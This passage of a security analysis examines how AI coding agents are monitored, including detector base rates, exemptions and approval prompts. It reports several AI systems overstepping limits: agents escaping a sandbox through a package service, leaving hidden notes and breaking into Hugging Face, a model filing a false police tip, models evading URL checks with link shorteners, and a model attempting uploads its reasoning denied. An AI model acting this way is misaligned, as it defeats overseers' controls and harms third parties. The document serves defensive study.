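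The *2026 Threat Hunting Report* from CrowdStrike, another security company, says that detection leads from AI agents are "tracking at 2.5x the rate of human-triggered leads". This figure is hard to use because CrowdStrike's press release says that they *grew* at 2.5 times the rate, which is a different claim, and neither document gives the underlying counts. The report's overall numbers are more informative. CrowdStrike's hunters get more than 14 million leads a day, from people and agents together, and send customers about 36,000 notifications a year, or roughly one for every 140,000 leads.

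### Why most blocks can be wrong

Even an accurate detector can produce mostly false alarms when attacks are rare. *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (Axelsson, 2000) gives the example of a small computer network that each day produces a million log records and suffers two intrusions. Each intrusion affects ten records, so 1 record in 50,000 belongs to an intrusion. If the detector catches every intrusion record and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two-thirds of its alarms are correct. If the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2% are correct.

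The calculation uses Bayes' theorem. If p is the share of commands that are harmful, d the detection rate and f the false-positive rate, then:

share of blocks that are correct = p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

In its main test, CARE detected 75.91% of harmful commands and blocked 0.91% of harmless ones. The table shows what a gate with those rates would do with a million commands.

| Harmful commands | Harmful commands blocked | Harmless commands blocked | Share of blocks that are correct |
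|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | 76 | 9,099 | 0.8% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 759 | 9,091 | 7.7% |
| 1 in 100 | 7,591 | 9,009 | 46% |

These prevalences are illustrative, because nobody has measured how often agents' commands are harmful in normal use, and Liu and colleagues say that public collections can't supply the true ratio. CARE's false-positive rate is also uncertain. If 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, the share of blocks that are correct could be from about 0.3% to 2.5%, based on that rate's confidence interval.

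Even if the gate caught every harmful command at that prevalence, only about 1.1% of its blocks would be correct, up from 0.8%. For half of its blocks to be correct at its current detection rate, it could block only about 1 in 13,000 harmless commands. Axelsson also concluded that the false-alarm rate is the limiting factor for an intrusion detector.

Narrowing what the gate checks is often more practical than making it 120 times more precise. A rule that applies only after an agent has read a password file covers far fewer commands, and a larger share of them should be harmful. This is the statistical argument for the linked rules in ActPlane and Tether.

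Axelsson also assumes that a person must handle every alarm. He cited evidence from power stations and paper mills that operators stop trusting an alarm well before half of its warnings are false. This doesn't happen to an agent, which can often rewrite a blocked command in a few seconds. If 99% of a gate's blocks were wrong, it would be useless for alerting a security team, but it might be tolerable as an automatic check, provided harmless work could easily continue another way.

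The experience of Gusto, a payroll company that uses auto mode, fits this. Anthropic reports that about 10% of Gusto's sessions have included a denial since mid-May 2026. At auto mode's measured false-positive rate of 0.4%, a session with 26 harmless checked actions would have about the same chance of a denial. Anthropic takes this rate as evidence that the check is "doing real work" without slowing people down. The figure shows that developers can live with the denials, but not that the denials were right.

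### Exempting known agents

Exempting known agents from a rule is the quickest way to remove false alarms. The Hacker News, reporting on the Sophos study, suggests narrowing noisy execution rules based on the agent's parent process, its workspace or the reputation of the download site. It suggests still applying credential rules to agents, because decrypting a browser's passwords is no safer when an agent does it.

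If a company exempts every process under `claude.exe`, the exemption also covers commands that a prompt injection makes the agent run, and any malware with the same filename. One of the fake AI programs in Sophos' case files was a malware loader called `claude.exe`. Checking the publisher's digital signature would exclude the impostor but not a hijacked agent, whose signature is still valid. Elastic, another security company, advises against automatically closing serious alerts just because Claude or Cursor appears in the process tree.

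Exemptions also tend to stay in place. *The Exclusion Ratchet* (Dhananjeyan and Kumaran, 2026) studied nine years of changes to SigmaHQ, a public collection of detection rules that many security products use. Maintainers added exclusions 1,642 times and withdrew them 304 times. An estimated 86.7% of exclusions were still in force after three years, probably because people review a rule when it raises alerts, and an exclusion stops the alerts that would prompt a review.

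Many exclusions are easy to exploit. Of those that named a file path, 64.1% would cover a program without special privileges if it had the right filename or location. The maintainers of one rule that can catch ransomware excluded everything in the Program Files folders and left a comment telling users to replace the folder with the specific applications they run. The broad exclusion was still there three and a half years later.

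Most of these rules predate coding agents, and a company may maintain its own exclusions better than a public project does. But an exemption for agents has the same weakness and a wider scope, since an agent can run almost any program. Any exemption a company needs should be limited to a particular agent and a particular action. For example, the company could let the signed Codex program use `certutil` to download from python.org, and set a date to review the exception.

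Fishbein suggests running agents in a container or virtual machine instead. This makes looser rules much safer, because the exemption then applies to an environment that needn't contain the user's browser passwords. GStack's browser automation would need its own test account there, which is extra work but better than giving it the developer's saved logins.

### Keeping the block and offering another way

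A company can also leave the rule in place and give the agent an acceptable way to finish the job. When a rule blocks `certutil`, for instance, the refusal could direct Codex to the company's software catalogue. In the ActPlane experiments, agents usually complied when a refusal included an explanation and usually didn't otherwise. In the Sophos log, Codex responded to an unexplained refusal by trying another program that attackers favour.

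In the keychain case, the agent needed one token but copied every stored secret to disk. macOS can return a single keychain item, and Elastic notes that Claude Code normally reads its own login token this way. A rule could therefore block full keychain dumps but let the agent read its own entry, disrupting little legitimate work.

Someone has to build and maintain each alternative, so this only makes sense for common tasks. It also doesn't help when the action itself is the problem. For example, an agent has no harmless way to make a program start at every login, because the rule is meant to prevent persistence. In such cases, the company has to decide whether agents may do it at all.

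### Adding the task

Knowing what the user asked for would settle many of these cases. If the user had told Codex to set up Python, the download was part of the job. Endpoint records don't contain that request, and collecting more records doesn't always make up for its absence.

Elastic describes an ambiguous case from a developer's Mac in July 2026. Shells running under Claude Code logged in to a web application at a temporary public address and retrieved spending figures. The session then opened a tunnel that made a service on the laptop reachable from the internet. It also installed LaunchAgents, which are macOS settings that start programs automatically, to keep the tunnel running and check it every minute. Even with several days of earlier records from the same machine, Elastic couldn't tell whether the developer was using an agent to manage a private dashboard from elsewhere or an intruder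 was securing remote access.

Elastic recommends keeping such alerts at high severity and recording both interpretations. No single rule covered the whole sequence, so an analyst had to reconstruct the session to reach even this ambiguous result. The user's messages to Claude Code would probably have quickly shown which interpretation was correct.

The harness has to share those messages with the monitor, and they may contain confidential material that employees didn't expect a security team to read. They can also be too vague to authorise anything in particular, which caused most of the auto mode misses that Anthropic examined. Even if the developer clearly asked for the tunnel, it would still expose the laptop to the internet.

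### Asking a person

The remaining option is to let the user decide. In Anthropic's experiment with planted commands, testers rejected only 13.6% of the dangerous ones. When Anthropic compared decisions on the same commands, auto mode blocked 800 that a tester had approved, while testers blocked six that auto mode had allowed. Anthropic also reports that Claude Code users approve 97% of permission prompts, but this is weaker evidence of carelessness, because if only 1 command in 10,000 is harmful, a perfectly attentive user would approve nearly everything too.

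Suppose a CARE-like gate refers its blocks to people instead of enforcing them, and 1 command in 10,000 is harmful. By the earlier arithmetic, reviewers get 9,175 prompts per million commands, 76 of them for harmful commands. If they reject 13.6% of those 76, they stop about 10 of the 100 harmful commands, whereas automatic blocking would have stopped 76. Anthropic's testers didn't know that a detector had flagged anything, and a warning might make people more careful, but probably not for long if 99% of warnings are false.

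People also become less critical with practice. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of code changes written by AI agents. As they gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and line-by-line comments fell by 22%. Approval of human-written changes fell in the same projects over the same period. The typical agent change didn't get smaller, so easier reviews don't seem to explain the rise. Some reviewers may have learned that the agents' code was good, but that wouldn't justify looking less closely. Code review is slower and more deliberate than answering a command prompt, so habituation to prompts could easily be worse.

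Many approval prompts don't give users enough information to decide carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files. In 80 of them the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative, such as one that showed `python3 setup.py` but not the script's contents.

Users who tire of permission prompts turn them off or tell the agent to stop asking. Among active command-line users of Claude Code, 62% have at some point turned off permission checks or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. A quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" simply to get rid of prompts, and three read the prompts carefully.

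That study also tested ConLeash, which limits each "Always Allow" to a boundary such as one folder, whereas the ordinary version unlocked the whole tool. Participants granted limited permissions 3.5 times as often with ConLeash. The study is small, but the design has a clear advantage because the limit still applies when the user clicks without reading.

Asking fewer, larger questions may also help. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Many of those rejections presumably concern the plan's quality rather than security, but they show that people are reading. If a plan includes "publish the local dashboard through a public tunnel", the developer can object before the agent splits the work into dozens of commands that each look routine.

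## What incidents show about the signals

Endpoint records contain many false alarms about agents and hardly any confirmed intrusions by them. Investigators later reconstructed four incidents from the second half of 2026, which provide evidence about real events rather than false alarms. Only one involved an attacker. In the other three, agents made unrequested connections during a test or an ordinary task.

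### The package service that became a way out

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well its models could find and exploit software flaws. It had turned off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and it ran the agents in a sandbox without direct internet access. The agents could still install software through an internal service that fetched packages from the internet. According to OpenAI's technical report, agents exploited previously unknown flaws in this service to make it fetch other material too. They looked for the test's answers on Hugging Face and broke into part of its production systems between 11 and 13 July.

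The agents' own connections looked normal because they went to the one host the agents were supposed to use. The package service then made the unexpected connection, to the internet. On 8 July, it contacted an open-source project's bug tracker, which a package service has no obvious reason to use.

Applying default deny to the package service would probably have caught this. The service only needs to reach the registries it copies from, and that short list rarely changes, so the rule should interrupt far less work than a similar list for the agents. A separate firewall would have to enforce the rule, because agents had already gained administrator control of the service in late June. The rule would still leave a gap, because the agents kept data and tools in an account on a public platform for storing software, and a package service may need that kind of platform for legitimate downloads.

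Agents' writes to the package service were another signal, available from May. Installing a package only requires reading from the service, but agents also left notes there for one another and eventually built up a shared message board. They didn't need to exploit a flaw, because OpenAI had given them a shared login that allowed writing. A read-only rule would have stopped the notes and disrupted little except jobs that publish packages. It might not have closed the route to the internet, since asking the service to fetch something can also count as reading. OpenAI restricted the permitted requests when it rebuilt the service on 6 July, but agents were leaving notes again two days later.

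On 9 July the sandbox's outbound controls blocked an agent's attempt to reach the internet directly, and the agent then went through the package service. A blocked connection alone would have made a poor alarm, because almost a quarter of the harmless runs in the tests by Davidovich and colleagues included one. It might be more useful in a rule that raises an alert when the package service contacts a host that a sandbox has just failed to reach.

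### Three weeks of alerts

OpenAI's monitoring picked up parts of this activity well before the intrusion:

| Date (2026) | What happened | Response |
|---|---|---|
| 26 May | Agents reach the internet through the package service | An internal team notices disallowed internet access around this time |
| 27 June | A security tool reports a port sweep | Responders trace it to the hacking test, and on-call staff advise that the test need not stop |
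| 5 July | An alert follows an outage of the package service | OpenAI takes the service offline and rebuilds it; testing resumes on 7 July |
| 8 July | Agents regain internet access | None reported |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face detects the intrusion |
| 19 July | A security tool reports unusual identity-related calls | OpenAI stops the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion | OpenAI informs Hugging Face |

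The June alert came 14 days before the first breach at Hugging Face. The responders worked out that agents were using the package service to exchange messages and move around the network, but staff let the test continue, and OpenAI doesn't explain why. A port sweep tries many ports to find out which ones respond. An agent that processes invoices has no reason to run one, but a sweep would look much less strange in a test of hacking ability.

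After agents regained internet access on 8 July, 11 days passed before the alert that led OpenAI to stop the tests. Hugging Face was faster. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, reports that its team had detected the intrusion earlier that week, largely with its own AI.

OpenAI now expects responders to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that a serious alert is false, so human judgement fails closed. A research team can tolerate an occasional needless pause, but the same rule would do more harm to a service that customers depend on.

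OpenAI also estimates that its current monitoring system, which reads the models' written reasoning along with their actions, would have paged the security team more than a day before the breach. In OpenAI's preliminary tests, Codex's reviewer would have flagged most of the dangerous actions in each run that OpenAI checked. The people who made these estimates already knew what they were looking for, and they gave no false-positive rate for either system. The sandbox also allowed requests to the package service, and Codex's reviewer normally doesn't check actions inside the sandbox, so its result depends on which actions OpenAI gave it to review.

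### A false tip to the police

On 9 October 2026, Anthropic published a report on unintended actions by its models. One model, Claude Haiku 4.5, had been inventing and carrying out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026), which quotes the report, one of these pages was about an unsolved murder and included a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing someone matching the description near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description.

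The police department's statement, reported in CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"*, dates the tip to 18 July. Anthropic discovered it on 28 September, 72 days later, and told the police on 7 October. The only control that stopped the tip was on the police website, which flagged it as spam, so it never reached investigators.

The destination was useless as a signal because the test chose its pages at random. The form submission was more informative, and a browser tool or a proxy that decrypts traffic could have recognised it. Anthropic had told the model not to log in, create accounts, enter personal data, buy anything or submit anything destructive, but had not prohibited submitting forms in general. A monitor that enforced those instructions exactly as written would have allowed the tip.

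Blocking every POST request would have caught it, but many websites also use POST for searches and background requests, so ordinary pages would stop working. Holding each form for approval would break fewer pages but still interrupt much of this test, which was about performing tasks on web pages. Running such tests on copies of websites avoids the problem, provided the agent can't reach the originals.

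Search Engine Journal's *Anthropic Says Claude Bypassed Site Limits During Internal Tests* describes an unreleased model that submitted a real government form after the practice copy failed to load or the model closed it by accident. An allowlist containing only the practice copy would have blocked the submission without affecting the intended task. In a different evaluation, Claude Haiku 4.5 was told to stop before the final submission but submitted several forms because it expected one more confirmation page. An instruction to stop before the last step is hard to follow or enforce when the page doesn't show which step is last.

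Some models also used link shorteners to get around the URL length limit in Anthropic's fetch tools. A short link acts as a relay, like OpenAI's package service, because the tool checks one address and the request ends up at another. Applying the limit again after each redirect would catch this without blocking ordinary short links.

Anthropic turned off live internet access for all its internal evaluations until it can confirm that its monitoring will "reliably catch behaviors like these". This is the simplest form of default deny. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic restricts Claude AI internet access after bypassing safeguards* reports that Anthropic dropped some public evaluations or moved them offline as a result. Anthropic also tested new detection and blocking tools on the reported cases, and the tools blocked every one. That test is a necessary first check, but it doesn't show how the tools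 handle new kinds of actions or how many legitimate actions they block.

### Qwen agents and invented Alibaba Cloud addresses

On 23 October 2026, the Canadian AI company Cohere was evaluating Qwen3.8-Flash-Next, a model from Alibaba that anyone can download. The task was to write a rule for detecting malicious downloads. InsiderLLM's *Stop Your Local Agent Calling Out*, which quotes Cohere's report of 26 October, reports that the agent instead listed the temporary folder, checked which transfer programs the machine had, read the name-server settings and tried to upload a test string to an Alibaba Cloud storage address in Beijing. The model had written in its reasoning that it would not use any tools.

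The sandbox had no route to the internet, so the upload failed immediately. Default deny didn't interfere with the task, because writing a detection rule doesn't require a connection. The three commands before the upload would have been much weaker signals, since agents often inspect a machine before starting work. Monitoring only the model's reasoning would have given no warning, unlike in OpenAI's case, where the models often wrote openly about what they were doing.

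Cohere puts the rate at less than one call in 100,000. CNA's *Alibaba AI model secretly tried to reach Beijing server in test* reports Cohere's estimate that a service handling 10 million agent actions a week could have up to 100 such attempts. Behaviour this rare would almost never appear in a test set of a few hundred commands, so a detector could score perfectly without being tested on such an attempt.

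People who run Qwen models at home had noticed similar requests since August. In one session, a user's agent fetched invented Alibaba storage links 16 times instead of the documentation page it had named. Another user logged 367 attempts and wrote a plugin to block them. In a third project, whose report doesn't name the model, the agent's page-viewing tool made 11 requests to similar addresses. Alibaba's server refused access, but one request's address contained a fragment of the user's working file, which the server received before it replied, so an error from the destination doesn't prove that nothing leaked.

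The plugin blocks a known pattern with almost no disruption to normal work, but it won't block the next invented host. An allowlist of development sites would block it, but would also produce the false positives that such lists bring. Its entries would need to be narrow. If a company keeps its own files on Alibaba Cloud and permits the whole storage domain, these requests would get out, just as the wildcard for Amazon storage let Davidovich and colleagues download blocked models.

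Nobody outside Alibaba knows why the models do this. Cohere suggests either a leftover from training or a deliberate attempt to contact Alibaba, but can't tell which is right. Outside researchers quoted in The Indian Express' *Alibaba’s AI model tried to ‘secretly’ reach China server* favour the first, because the model could have learned to store files on Alibaba's servers if its training tasks routinely did so. They also object to an experiment in which Cohere gave the model the start of a download command and let it finish. Adding the option that saves a file raised the share of answers containing a web address from 4% to 92%. This helps to explain what triggers the behaviour, but is little guide to how often it happens unprompted. Cohere maintains that the original upload attempt happened without such help. Cohere sells competing models, so it has a commercial interest in the story, but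 it has published the recordings for others to check.

The firewall can block the connection before anyone knows whether a person, a prompt injection or a habit the model learned in training caused it. The cause matters more afterwards, when someone has to decide whether to investigate a break-in or replace the model.

InsiderLLM also tested several ways of cutting off an agent's network on Ubuntu, and two of them failed without an error message. A service setting that is supposed to remove network access let everything through, and a firewall rule for the agent's user account also refused the last packets of other users' connections.

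Alibaba had an earlier warning of its own from ROME, an agent it was training.

AI Productivity describes firewall alerts that recurred with no clear pattern until staff compared their times with the training records. The alerts had occurred when the agent was using tools and running code. In one case, the agent had, without being instructed to, opened a reverse SSH tunnel, an outbound connection that lets an outside machine connect back in.

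### The altered Claude Code extension

An attacker used the same kind of tunnel on 29 October 2026. Cursor said in a statement quoted in CNA's *Cursor says up to 5,000 users affected by tampered Claude Code extension* that its extension marketplace carried a maliciously modified version of Anthropic's Claude Code extension from about 2:27 a.m. to 1:35 p.m. Pacific time, affecting up to 5,000 users. Cursor removed the extension, shut the marketplace and rebuilt it.

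The malicious code ran as soon as the editor loaded the extension. Help Net Security's *Claude Code extension poisoned with persistent SSH backdoor* (2026) describes four actions that a monitor on the machine could have observed:

- It added the attacker's key to `authorized_keys`, the file that lists who may log in over SSH.
- It opened an SSH tunnel to the attacker's server and retried about every 60 seconds.
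- It set itself to start again after a reboot.
- It sent the attacker details of the machine, including the username and public IP address.

A harness hook would have received none of this, because the model never issued a tool call. A scan for stolen credentials would probably have missed the data too, since the code sent the names of up to 40 environment variables that looked like passwords or tokens, but not their values. Because the extension carried Claude Code's name, a broad exemption for Claude's processes could have covered it.

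The change to `authorized_keys` is the best candidate for a block. Developers occasionally add a key themselves, but a coding extension has little reason to do it for them. The tunnel is harder to judge by itself. Developers use SSH to push code to Git servers and work on remote machines, so blocking the protocol would stop a lot of legitimate work. Restricting SSH to known hosts would block the connection to the attacker's server and still allow most of that work.

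A rule that links the tunnel with the start-up entry would also have flagged the ambiguous Mac session that Elastic investigated in July. The extension's case is much clearer because it also involved a new login key.

No report describes a monitor blocking the code on a user's machine. The damage was limited mostly by luck. Cursor says that switching on the SSH service requires administrator rights, which the extension lacked on most Mac and Windows machines. The code also often skipped this step on Macs because of a faulty check. But Cursor's notice confirms that on affected machines the code still installed the key and the start-up entry and sent the data, according to Mynavi News' *Claude Codeを装う悪意ある拡張機能がCursorで配布、SSHバックドア設置を試みる* (2026). Removing the extension isn't enough to clean a machine, because the start-up scripts are separate files.

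Cursor told users to look for the label `svc-telemetry` in their `authorized_keys` file. This check finds infected machines with almost no false positives, but nobody could have written it before the attack. The extension was available for eleven hours, but that figure doesn't measure how quickly anyone noticed it. Its location was also unclear at first. The security company Phorion reported finding it on Open VSX, a public marketplace, while Cursor's notice places it on Cursor's own marketplace.

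### What the case reports leave out

When an allowlist blocks a harmful connection, the event is usually logged but not written up in a report. Published incidents are therefore mostly failures, and they can't show how often a control succeeds. Cohere's blocked upload is an exception, partly because it involved a competitor's model.

Incidents that nobody notices are also missing. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) discloses three cases in which Claude gained unauthorised access to real systems, which the company found only by reviewing old transcripts. According to SecurityWeek, the review covered roughly 141,000 transcripts but missed a separate batch. That batch contained a fourth case, from January, which might have stayed hidden if Anthropic had not come across the batch in August while preparing material for outside investigators.

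Hindsight distorts the cases that do come to light, because investigators work backwards from the harm and already know which events matter. OpenAI acknowledges that some early signals could have prompted a faster response "with the benefit of hindsight". The port sweep of 27 June now looks like an obvious warning, but OpenAI doesn't say how many similar alerts its staff handled that month, or how many were harmless. Without those numbers, nobody can work out how much harmless work staff would have interrupted by stopping a test after every port sweep.

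None of the reports measured how much the rules proposed for these incidents would disrupt normal work, so the table below gives a judgement based on what each rule would block.

| Incident | Observable event | Noticed or blocked? | Delay | Rule that could have caught it | Likely cost to normal work |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's agents reach Hugging Face | Package service contacts hosts that aren't package registries | Noticed in part; earlier alerts didn't end the tests | 11 days from renewed internet access to the alert that did | Let the package service reach only its registries | Low |
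| False police tip | Form submission on a live website | Missed by Anthropic; flagged as spam by the police website | 72 days | Hold forms on live sites for approval | High for web tasks, low if tests use copies |
| Qwen upload in Cohere's sandbox | Upload to cloud storage during a writing task | Blocked | None | Default deny | None for this task |
| Similar requests on home machines | Requests to invented storage addresses | Users found them in logs; some requests went out | Not reported | Narrow allowlist of development sites | Moderate |
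| Altered Claude Code extension | New SSH login key, start-up entry and outbound tunnel | Removed from the marketplace; no reported block on users' machines | About 11 hours until removal | Stop extensions from changing `authorized_keys` | Low |
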